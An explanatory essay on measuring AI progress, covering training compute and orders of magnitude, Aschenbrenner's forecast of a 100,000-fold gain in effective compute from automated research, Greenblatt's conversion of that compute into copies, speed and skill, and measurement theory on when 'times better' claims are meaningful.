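# Measuring AI progress on a single scale: logarithmic units and the limits of "times better" forecasts

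## Compute, benchmarks and logarithmic scales

Some forecasters hold that artificial intelligence (AI) could become 100,000 times better in a single year. That figure has to be a multiple of some quantity, usually the computing power that goes into AI systems or the scores those systems get on tests.

### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and benchmarks

A modern AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training, which means repeatedly running the model on data such as text and changing the parameters a little each time to improve the model's predictions. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

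The research nonprofit Epoch AI keeps a large public database of these totals, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the counting rules. Each total covers the main training run and any later fine-tuning. A multiplication fused with an addition counts as two operations. Epoch AI does not adjust for numerical precision, so a low-precision operation counts the same as a high-precision one.

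Many developers do not publish their models' training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. It prefers to work from the model's design and the amount of training data. If it can't, it uses the chips and the length of the training run, the cost, or in some cases the model's test scores. Estimates based on test scores can't be used to check whether compute predicts test scores. Epoch AI grades its estimates as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, nine times in ten.

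Our World in Data also states these margins in orders of magnitude. An *order of magnitude* (OOM) is a factor of ten, so five OOM are a factor of 100,000. The three margins are about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 OOM.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November 5) reports that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4-fold to 6-fold). That is about 10,000-fold in all. The rate differs somewhat for other selections of models. Our World in Data reports 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for all "notable" models, a group that includes systems for vision, games and biology.

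Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla, of Epoch AI, estimated that it improves roughly 3-fold a year for language models. He mentioned that the programmer Andrej Karpathy was retraining GPT-2, a 2019 model, with modern methods at much lower cost. A 3-fold improvement means that a developer can reach last year's result with a third of last year's compute, not that the result itself tripled. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) explains that Epoch AI measured the compute needed to reach a given error in predicting the next piece of text, and that a model can get better at practical tasks without any change in that error.

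A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that a model gets right, which cannot exceed 100%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. No later model can beat that score by more than two percentage points, however much better it is at mathematics. A 100,000-fold improvement could therefore show up in such a score only if the earlier model had scored almost zero.

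### Growth rates and doubling times

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and the logarithm of 10,000 is 4. Multiplying a number by 10 adds 1 to its logarithm, which is one order of magnitude (OOM). Multiplying it by 3 adds about 0.48. A quantity that triples every year therefore gains about 0.48 OOM a year. Over two years it grows 9-fold, or about 0.95 OOM.

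Doubling adds 0.30 to the logarithm. At 0.48 a year this takes 0.63 of a year, or about 7.6 months. For any yearly growth factor *g*:

- orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*
- doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 ÷ log₁₀ *g*

The table applies these formulas to some of the rates that Epoch AI tracks, to Sevilla's figure for efficiency, and to the 100,000-fold claim.

| Quantity | Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Years to grow 100,000-fold |
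|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 21 months | 28.9 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | 12.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency of language models | 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 10.5 |
| Frontier training compute | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 7.2 |
| The claim at issue | 100,000× | 5.00 | 22 days | 1 |

So a quantity that grows 100,000-fold in a year has to double about every three weeks. The other rates in the table are already high by the standards of technology. In an earlier report, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was then growing 4-fold a year and compared this with some of the fastest expansions on record. Mobile phone adoption peaked at 2-fold a year in the 1980s, and human genome sequencing peaked at 3.3-fold a year between 2008 and 2015.

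Small differences between growth rates compound into large ones. Over five years, the fairly narrow confidence interval for annual growth in frontier compute, 4-fold to 6-fold, becomes a range from about 1,000-fold to about 7,800-fold. In orders of magnitude, that range is 3.0 to 3.9, which is one reason forecasters like the unit.

### The same numbers on two axes

Equal distances represent equal additions on a linear axis and equal multiplications on a logarithmic one. The next table shows how high five well-known models would sit on linear and logarithmic charts one metre tall. The linear chart runs from zero to the largest value. The logarithmic chart runs from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so each order of magnitude takes up about 17 centimetres. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Our World in Data and the others from Epoch AI.

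| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 0.002 mm | 46 mm |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.3 mm | 415 mm |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 22 mm | 720 mm |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 532 mm | 950 mm |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 mm | 996 mm |

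The chart's linear axis makes GPT-2 and GPT-3 invisible, so the history of the field appears to begin around 2023. But GPT-3 took about 160 times the compute of GPT-2, a far larger multiple than the one between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If compute starts at *C* and grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it equals *C* × *gᵗ*, and its logarithm is log *C* + *t* × log *g*. The logarithm therefore rises by the same amount, log *g*, every year. On a linear axis, the yearly steps keep growing. At 5-fold growth a year, the values 1, 5, 25 and 125 are separated by steps of 4, 20 and 100.

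The five models do not lie exactly on a straight line. Compute rose about 45-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which is nearer 3-fold a year than 5-fold. Growth may have slowed. In May 2025 Redwood Research guessed that the rate would fall to about 3.5-fold a year, partly because it did not expect training runs to keep getting longer. But five hand-picked models are weak evidence of a trend, and Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. A larger run than Astra's may be missing from the data.

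Training compute has grown more than 100,000-fold, though it took six years. In Epoch AI's list, the first model to pass 100,000 times the compute of GPT-2 is xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, with about 184,000 times as much. This multiple compares the number of arithmetic operations used to train the two models. Whether it makes sense to call Grok 3 184,000 times better than GPT-2 is a separate question.

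### Two uses of a logarithm

People use logarithms for two purposes that are easy to confuse. A logarithmic axis spaces values by powers of ten so that a wide range fits on the page, and using one implies nothing about the quantity's effects in the world. Describing a relationship as logarithmic is a factual claim, which can be false, that the thing of interest rises by equal amounts each time the measured quantity rises tenfold.

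The same difference on a logarithmic scale can correspond to very different multiples, depending on which physical quantity one compares. Seismologists, for example, calculate an earthquake's magnitude from the logarithm of the wave amplitude their instruments record. According to the United States Geological Survey, each whole step in magnitude means ten times the amplitude and about 31 times the energy. An earthquake of magnitude 8 therefore has 100,000 times the amplitude of one of magnitude 3 and releases roughly 30 million times the energy.

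Neither is a multiple of damage. Seismologists use another measure, intensity, for the shaking at a particular place, and they judge it from the effects on people, buildings and the natural environment, as LibreTexts' *Reading Magnitude versus Intensity* explains. One earthquake has a single magnitude but many intensities, since a town near the source shakes harder than a town far away. A claim that each step in magnitude adds an equal amount of damage would need support from damage records, because the logarithm in the definition of magnitude is no evidence for it.

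Likewise, a chart of AI training compute on a logarithmic axis shows how compute grew, but not how much it improved performance. Redwood Research made a factual claim about that effect when it guessed how performance on practical software tasks would respond to more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It expected performance to rise roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute for at least two or three further orders of magnitude.

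The effect of a 100,000-fold increase in compute depends heavily on how performance is related to compute. If a score *S* follows *S* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *C*, where *C* is compute, the increase adds 5*b* to the score, or 30 points if we assume for illustration that each tenfold increase adds 6. If performance instead grows as a power of compute, say *C* to the power 0.1, the same increase multiplies performance by about 3.2. Both relationships are consistent with the same chart of compute over time, so distinguishing them requires data on compute and performance together. The formulas that researchers fit to such data are known as scaling laws.

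Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It reports that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while compute grew exponentially. A logarithmic relationship would produce this pattern. But the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, also appeared in September 2024, and for models without this ability the pace was only 6 points a year. Epoch AI fits a single 5-fold trend to frontier training compute for the whole period since 2020, so the logarithm of training compute cannot by itself explain why the index's pace more than doubled.

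### Inputs, test results and effects

Much of the confusion over "times better" comes from taking a multiple measured for one kind of quantity and applying it to another. *Inputs* are the compute, money and research work that developers put in. *Test results* are what models achieve under set conditions, such as benchmark scores or the length of the tasks they can complete. *Effects* are what happens when people use the models, such as a change in a firm's output or a country's income.

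Multiples work well for inputs, because it is clear what twice as many dollars or operations means. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reported that the AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Annualized, that is a rise of about 90-fold, or just under two orders of magnitude. But spending and compute can grow by different multiples, because the amount of computing that a dollar buys keeps changing. Algorithmic efficiency also counts as an input because, although researchers need a test to measure it, the quantity they multiply or divide is compute.

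Test results are measured in different units. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, a point on the ECI has no everyday meaning, and a task length is in hours of human work.

Effects are the hardest to measure. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* gives several reasons: real problems are messier than test questions, developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly, and people need time to fit new tools into their work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of them met the standard it sets for employees, including the two models at the top of the ECI, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This was a test at a single organisation, so it does not measure effects either, but it comes closer than a benchmark score does.

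## Where the figure of 100,000 times in a year comes from

The best-known argument for a 100,000-fold gain in one year comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He made it in June 2024 in "From AGI to Superintelligence", chapter II of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected this gain in *effective compute*, the compute that an older reference method would need to match a given model's performance.

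Effective compute can grow while the number of operations stays the same. Suppose a new training method reaches last year's performance with a tenth of the compute. If a developer adopts it and uses as much compute as last year, the model has ten times last year's effective compute, because the old method would have needed ten times as many operations to match it. Such savings come from better data as well as better algorithms, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, so the usual name "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading.

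### The derivation

Aschenbrenner's argument has four steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency improves by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year.
2. At that rate, human researchers would produce about 5 OOM of improvement in a decade.
3. Once AI systems can do the whole job of an AI researcher, a company can run millions of copies, and these do the decade's work in a year or less.
4. Effective compute therefore rises by "5+ OOMs" in a year, which is 100,000-fold or more.

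The evidence for the yearly rate is in an earlier chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "I. From GPT-4 to AGI". Aschenbrenner relied on a trend of 0.5 OOM a year for image-recognition models between 2012 and 2021, and on a similar estimate by Epoch AI for language models, which has wider error bars. Sevilla's estimate of roughly 3-fold a year is almost the same, but over a decade 3-fold growth compounds to 59,000-fold and 0.5 OOM a year to 100,000-fold.

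The figure depends mostly on the third step. To estimate how many automated researchers a company could run, Aschenbrenner supposed that by 2027 AI companies would have tens of millions of chips, each equivalent to an Nvidia A100 and costing about $1 an hour. At the price OpenAI then charged for GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The chips could therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips' output would match that of nearly 200 million people. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of about 100 million people.

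The figure of 100 tokens a minute is a guess based on a person's internal monologue, and Aschenbrenner presented the calculation only as a plausibility check. He compared the result with the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading AI company in 2024. He estimated that research effort would increase about a million-fold, allowing for the speed at which the copies would work.

He expected research to go about ten times faster, not a million times faster, and thought even the tenfold figure was conservative. If the pace of research followed a simple power of effort, those two numbers would imply that each tenfold increase in effort raises the pace by only about 47%.

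The main reason for the gap is that researchers need chips to run experiments, and the automated researchers would have no more chips than the humans they replaced. Aschenbrenner still found it hard to believe that the automated researchers could not use the chips ten times as well. They could try out ideas on small models and spend the equivalent of centuries checking an experiment before running it. Colleagues he asked at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects.

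Aschenbrenner thought perhaps the most compelling counterargument came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside AI companies produce most of the progress on frontier algorithms. Bradbury argued that this was because the academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that most of them were not working on large language models, and that the rest did not know what the companies had learned and kept secret. Both explanations fit the facts, so we can't tell from this example how much extra researchers would achieve without extra chips.

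He also accepted that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so he roughly estimated how much research effort had to grow to keep up the old pace. At 0.5 OOM a year, efficiency improves 100-fold in four years, and research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps 10-fold over such a period. A million-fold increase in effort would be far more than that, so he thought it would bring a large burst of progress, even if the burst did not sustain itself.

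The tenfold speed-up is a judgment, and the final multiple is extremely sensitive to it. A year at ten times the normal pace brings 5 OOM, or 100,000-fold. A year at five times the normal pace brings 2.5 OOM, or about 316-fold, and at three times it brings 1.5 OOM, or about 32-fold. Halving the assumed speed-up from ten to five therefore cuts the multiple by a factor of more than 300. Aschenbrenner expected the speed-up to arrive in stages, reaching 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 times a year later, and at least 10 times in 2028 or 2029. The 100,000-fold figure applies only to the last stage, when AI has completely taken over AI research.

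### Other numbers of the same size

Several other quantities in the two chapters are also about 100,000, which makes the claim easy to misquote.

| Quantity | Size | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | about 100,000× | Growth over four years, from more chips and better algorithms together |
| Effective compute, in the year after AI takes over AI research | 100,000× or more | Growth over one year, from better algorithms alone |
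| Researchers at a leading AI company | over 100,000× | Automated workers compared with a few hundred people |
| Experiments the size of GPT-4 | 100,000 a year | A count of training runs |
| Research effort | about 1,000,000× | Total work of the automated researchers compared with that of the human staff |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | about 10× | Progress per year compared with the old trend |

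Aschenbrenner reached the four-year figure by adding the 2 to 3 OOM he expected from larger computing clusters to the 1 to 3 OOM he expected from better algorithms, with a best guess of about 5 OOM in total. The count of experiments follows from this total, because a training run of GPT-4's size would be small after 5 OOM of growth. Only the second row concerns how much AI systems themselves would change in a single year. Reading the four-year figure as a one-year figure makes the forecast seem much more extreme than it was, since 5 OOM over four years is only about 18-fold a year.

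### The size of the jump in ability

Aschenbrenner called the jump "qualitative", not a 100,000-fold increase in intelligence. He compared it to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student, but starting from systems that already matched expert AI researchers. He chose this comparison because he thought GPT-2 wrote about as well as a preschooler might, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their exams. He estimated that GPT-4 had 4.5 to 6 OOM more effective compute than GPT-2, so another 5 OOM should bring another jump of about that size.

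He admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", and critics agreed. One objected that a preschooler can learn new skills and plan how to learn them, which neither model could do. If GPT-2 was never much like a preschooler, the gap between the two models is a poor measure of the gap between a preschooler and a teenager.

Another difficulty with the comparison is that GPT-4 differed from GPT-2 in more than effective compute. Developers had also found ways to get more out of a trained model, for example by teaching it to follow instructions, letting it reason in steps or giving it tools. Aschenbrenner called this "unhobbling". He thought the gains were roughly as large as those from compute or algorithms, but hard to put on the same scale. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 therefore came from about 5 OOM plus something of unknown size, and we can't tell from it what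 5 OOM would do alone. He expected more unhobbling in the future, so his forecast of an equally large jump may still be reasonable, but it isn't based on effective compute alone.

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude came from raw compute and only 1 to 2 from better algorithms. In the year of automated research, all five would come from algorithms. The comparison therefore works only if effective compute is a sound unit, meaning that an order of magnitude from algorithms is worth as much as one from chips.

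### Orders of magnitude of what?

One critic of the essays called the OOM a made-up unit because Aschenbrenner used the term for growth in compute, better algorithms and improvements in ability. The critic could not tell what the vertical axis of the main chart measured, but did not object to powers of ten themselves.

A defender replied that the axis does have a unit, since researchers measure both compute and algorithmic efficiency in training operations. The defender added that even unhobbling can in principle go on the scale, by estimating how much extra training compute would have improved the model by the same amount. The critic answered that nobody had really measured the contribution from unhobbling, so the total had not been measured either.

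The defender is right about the claim for a single year. The "5+ OOMs" come from algorithmic efficiency, which has a definition and published estimates, and Aschenbrenner expected any gains from unhobbling to add to them. The critic has a better case against the labels on the chart. A point on the vertical axis stands for an amount of effective compute, but no definition connects that amount to the labels beside it, such as "preschooler" and "smart high schooler".

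Another critic read the claim as a prediction that language models would produce output 100,000 times faster on the same hardware, and argued that few kinds of algorithm have ever improved that quickly. For example, the critic pointed out that theoretical progress on matrix multiplication, the main operation inside a language model, has been slow since about 1990.

But Aschenbrenner's claim was about the compute needed to train a model to a given level. A method can reduce that compute without making any single operation faster. One of his examples is the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which corrected an earlier rule for how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. The correction reduced training compute by a factor of 3 or more, although a matrix multiplication took as long as before.

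A gain in training efficiency usually also reduces the compute needed to run a model, though by a smaller factor. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model's size, and so the compute needed to run it, grows with the square root of its training compute. If that rule holds, a method that trains an equally good model with 100,000 times less compute would produce a model that takes about 316 times less compute to run. So even on favorable assumptions, the critic was attacking a number about 300 times larger than the one Aschenbrenner's argument supports.

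The critic's underlying doubt is still fair, because nobody knows whether another 5 OOM of efficiency exist. With that gain, developers could train a model of GPT-4's quality using about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, far fewer than GPT-2 took. Aschenbrenner agreed that there must be a limit, and noted that improving on GPT-4 by 25 OOM is impossible because it would leave fewer than ten operations for the whole training run. He considered 5 OOM plausible because researchers had found about that much in the previous decade, often through very simple changes, and because people learn from far less data than models do.

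### Converting effective compute into copies, speed and skill

For the first year after AI takes over AI research, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a median forecast of 6 OOM, ten times Aschenbrenner's minimum. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), he tried to work out what a large gain in effective compute would achieve. He observed that a developer can use better algorithms to run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, or make each copy more capable. He proposed one possible split, in which each order of magnitude would give the developer 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and about 1.2 standard deviations of skill.

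A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely a group is spread around its average. If a skill follows the usual bell curve, a person one SD above the average does better than 84% of the group. Greenblatt applied the measure to people within a profession. He also offered an alternative based on rank, in which each order of magnitude improves an AI system's rank among professionals 20-fold, for example from 1,000th best to 50th best.

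Greenblatt worked through 6 OOM. The table applies the same rates to the 5 OOM of the 100,000-fold claim.

| What the developer gets | Per OOM | For 5 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| More copies | 3× | 243× |
| Higher speed | 1.25× | about 3× |
| Total work (copies × speed) | 3.75× | about 740× |
| Skill, measured in SDs | +1.2 SD | +6 SD |
| Skill, measured by rank | 20× better rank | 3.2 million× better rank |

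On these assumptions, a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute gives about 740 times as much work, done by more skilled workers. The 740 is a true multiple, since one can count the copies and time them. The skill gain of 6 SD is an addition, and it can't be multiplied into the 740 or expressed as a number of times better.

Ranks show why. Greenblatt gave approximate ranks for a profession of 2 million people:

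| SDs above the median | Rank | Improvement in rank over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | 300,000 | about 3× |
| 2 | 50,000 | 6× |
| 3 | 2,700 | about 19× |
| 4 | 63 | about 43× |

Each row adds 1 SD, but the improvement in rank keeps getting larger. 5 SD is already slightly above the best person in the profession. Rank also does not measure how much more a person gets done. The 50th-best engineer might produce almost as much as the 10th-best, or half as much, depending on the work.

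The two versions of the conversion also give different end points for AI. Greenblatt guessed that at the point of full automation each copy of the AI would be about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher, who is around 4.5 SD above the median in a profession of 2 million. Adding 6 SD takes it to about 10.5. Under the rank version, a 3.2-million-fold improvement makes it as good as the best researcher from 320,000 Earths, which is only about 7 SD above the median on the same bell curve. Greenblatt put the limit of natural human variation at 7 to 9 SD, so the AI is at the edge of that limit under the rank version and well past it if 6 SD are added.

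He preferred SDs overall, and based his view that ranks understate progress beyond the human range on the game of Go. The best Go program that developers could now build might have 3 to 8 OOM more effective compute than the first to beat the top human player, and he thought it would easily defeat the best player from a billion Earths. He thought ranks might be more accurate close to the level of the top humans.

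The estimate of 1.2 SD rests on thin evidence. Greenblatt compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams with known human scores. GPT-4's lead ranged from 0.5 SD on the SAT to 1.9 SD on a calculus exam, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOM more effective compute. Later OpenAI models improved by about 1 SD in programming and mathematics contests with each increase of roughly 10 times in compute. These SDs measure the spread among people who sit exams or enter contests, and Greenblatt noted that applying them to the spread within a profession is a messy approximation.

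Other evidence suggests larger gains. He got 2 to 6 SD per OOM from the weak correlation between human brain size and IQ, and 2 to 4 from the Go program AlphaGo Zero. He gave the brain comparison little weight, but it still raised his estimate. If the true value could be anywhere from 1 to 6 SD per OOM, 5 OOM are worth between 5 and 30 SD.

Greenblatt called the post more speculative and confusing than his usual work. He said the figure of 1.2 sounds more precise than it is, and that he meant a bit above 1 SD "with huge error bars". He also warned that his division between copies, speed and skill might not be the best one. A developer also could not simply exchange one for another. In a later comment, he guessed that putting all the effort into skill would raise the gain only to 1.3 or 1.4 SD per OOM.

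The starting point is uncertain too. Greenblatt guessed that when AI takes over a company's research, the company could run about 20,000 copies of it at 50 times human speed, which is equivalent to a million workers. Aschenbrenner's figure was 100 million. Multiplying by 740 gives 740 million workers from Greenblatt's figure and 74 billion from Aschenbrenner's.

Greenblatt also tried a method that avoids effective compute. He supposed that AI would make five years of ordinary progress in one year, and that at the ordinary rate it had taken two years to go from the level of a typical employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers. Five years of progress would then cover 2.5 times that distance. If that distance is 3 SD, the gain is 7.5 SD, close to the 7.2 SD that his first method gives for 6 OOM. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence because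 he made up the inputs as an example.

So much skill would probably be more useful in some fields than in others. In AI research, the best people seem to achieve far more than typical ones, which suggests that extra skill would keep helping for a while. In other fields, the benefit might level off soon after the level of the best human. Greenblatt nevertheless thought that after 6 OOM, the equivalent of 4 billion workers, all better than any human, would vastly outcompete the rest of the world at intellectual work.

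### "10,000 times smarter"

Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has made several public predictions of this kind in much less clear units. In 2017 he predicted that within 30 years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human, as Pressman reported in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (2017). IQ is at least a defined scale, but its definition makes the prediction meaningless. Test designers set the average at 100 and one SD at 15 points, so a thousand times the average would be an IQ of 100,000, which is 6,660 SD above the average. On the bell curve the designers assume, the highest-scoring person among 8 billion would be little more than 6 SD above the average.

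In his later predictions, he stopped using IQ and changed what he compared AI with. In October 2023, he expected artificial general intelligence to be ten times more intelligent than all of humanity combined, CNN (2023) reported. In June 2024, he predicted systems 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person on the planet, according to Daniel (2024). In December 2025, he told South Korea's president that AI would be 10,000 times smarter than "us", according to SpaceDaily (2025). If one could add up intelligence across people, humanity combined would have about 8 billion times as much as an average person, so the 2023 prediction would be by far the most extreme, even though it has the smallest multiple.

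Son took the figure of 10,000 from a comparison between human and goldfish brains. In a 2023 speech, he explained that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person. Using that ratio to describe how much "smarter" something is assumes that intelligence grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Aschenbrenner, arguing that algorithms still have a lot of room to improve, made an observation that counts against this assumption: some animals have about as many neurons as humans do, yet humans are much smarter.

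## What measurement theory says about "times better"

Son's prediction of AI "10,000 times smarter" than people assumes that intelligence can be compared in multiples. Many numbered things cannot be compared this way. House number 40, for example, is not twice house number 20. Measurement theory is the study of what numbers can represent, and its best-known classification of scales grew out of an argument about loudness.

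In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensations can be measured. Its 19 members debated for seven years and never agreed. They used a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens as their test case. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens argued that they were mainly disagreeing about what "measurement" means. He proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, and that each supports different statements.

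### Scale types and the test of meaning

Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the facts they represent. Multiplying every length in inches by 2.54 preserves these facts, because it only converts the lengths to centimetres. Adding 10 to every length does not, because the length of two rods laid end to end would no longer be the sum of their lengths.

| Scale | Permitted changes to the numbers | What the numbers support | Example |
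|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any swap that keeps different things apart | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | More or less | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Comparing the sizes of differences | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Multiples | Length, weight, counts |

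Each type also supports the statements in the rows above it. In *Meaningful, Useful, and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukias credit the philosopher Patrick Suppes with a general test based on this idea. A statement that uses a scale is meaningful only if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true.

*Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* gives a standard example of a weather presenter who wrongly calls today twice as warm as yesterday because the temperature rose from 20 to 40 degrees Fahrenheit. The claim fails in Celsius, where the same temperatures are about −7 and 4. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. A rise from 100 to 120 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 20 to 30, and this remains true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit.

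The multiple fails because the zero on both scales is set by convention. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so its zero is not arbitrary. In kelvins, the presenter's temperatures are about 266.5 and 277.6, which makes today 4% hotter than yesterday. That figure has a physical meaning because the molecules of a simple gas have on average 4% more energy of motion today.

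Stevens added that only a ratio scale justifies taking logarithms, which matters for any forecast in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Going from 10 to 100 degrees Celsius looks like a gain of one OOM, but the same change is 0.63 OOM in Fahrenheit (50 to 212) and 0.12 OOM in kelvins (283 to 373). Only the kelvin figure is meaningful, because kelvins are the only ratio scale of the three.

A forecast of five OOM therefore has to name a quantity with a true zero, such as training operations, dollars or hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no true zero. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150, only because it changed how it sets the scale.

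### From a test score to capability

A benchmark score has a true zero, so a model that scores 20% has solved twice as many tasks as one that scores 10%. But few people care about those particular tasks. Lewis, who wrote his essay as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, described two steps from a score to what people want to know. The first goes from the measurement to the thing measured, and the second from the thing measured to what we care about.

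Suppose one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4. The scores are evidence of how well each student answers questions like these, which is evidence of how good they are at mathematics. The student with 6 is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that student 50% better.

Sometimes both steps are reliable enough to preserve a multiple. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a stopwatch is accurate and speed over a short distance is roughly what people mean by "fast". A stopwatch measures a footballer's speed just as accurately, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Lewis noted that the great midfielder Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times harder. Yet the best players can be orders of magnitude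 ahead of the rest in earnings or championships.

Scores rank models correctly by capability if a higher score goes with more of the thing measured, and more of the thing measured goes with more capability. Comparing differences in capability requires both links to be straight lines, and comparing multiples requires straight lines through zero. Suppose, for example, that a developer tests three models a year apart and they score 10, 20 and 40.

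| If capability is equal to | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 3 ÷ model 1 | Second year's gain ÷ first year's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the score | 10 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| the score squared | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 16 | 4 |
| the square root of the score | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| the logarithm (base 2) of the score | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | no fixed value | 1 |

The models come in the same order in every row, but the link determines whether the newest is 2, 4 or 16 times as capable as the oldest, and whether progress is speeding up. The last row has no fixed multiple because changing the unit of the score adds a constant to every logarithm. Real links are also noisy, so even the order is only probable.

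The right link can differ from one use to another. Suppose a system's success rate rises from 90% to 99%. It now fails a tenth as often but succeeds only 10% more often. For an autopilot, failures are what matter, so "ten times better" is a fair description. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, where Lewis thought any success at all might be transformative, the same change yields about 10% more discoveries.

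In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) applied similar reasoning to FrontierMath, which then had about 300 problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one, its score rises by 20 percentage points. That could mean that mathematical ability is improving faster, or that the model has picked up one skill that 60 fairly similar problems happened to need. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at which problems the model solved.

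Even the ranking of two models can be uncertain. One may solve more of FrontierMath's easier problems and the other more of its hardest ones, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash seemed to do in late 2025. Which is better at mathematics then depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

Lizka was more comfortable with measures in natural units, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. Lewis was less comfortable with them because, although task length is a ratio scale, a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable.

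### Odds of winning

Competitive games are a case where a multiple of strength has an exact meaning. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength *S*, and for players A and B:

- odds that A beats B = *S*(A) ÷ *S*(B)
- chance that A beats B = *S*(A) ÷ (*S*(A) + *S*(B))

If a player's strength doubles, their odds of beating any given opponent also double, and a player with zero strength always loses. Strength in this sense is therefore measured on a ratio scale.

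Chess Elo ratings are the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. A rating is 400 × log₁₀ *S* plus a constant. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, whether the ratings are 200 and 300 or 2,900 and 3,000. The chess authorities could add 1,000 points to everyone's rating without changing any predictions. Elo is therefore only an interval scale, so having half of another player's rating does not mean being half as good.

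Doubling a player's strength adds about 120 Elo points, and a tenfold increase adds 400. A 100,000-fold increase adds 2,000, roughly the gap between a beginner rated 800 and the best human players, rated about 2,800. So one player can be 100,000 times stronger than another at chess in a well-defined sense.

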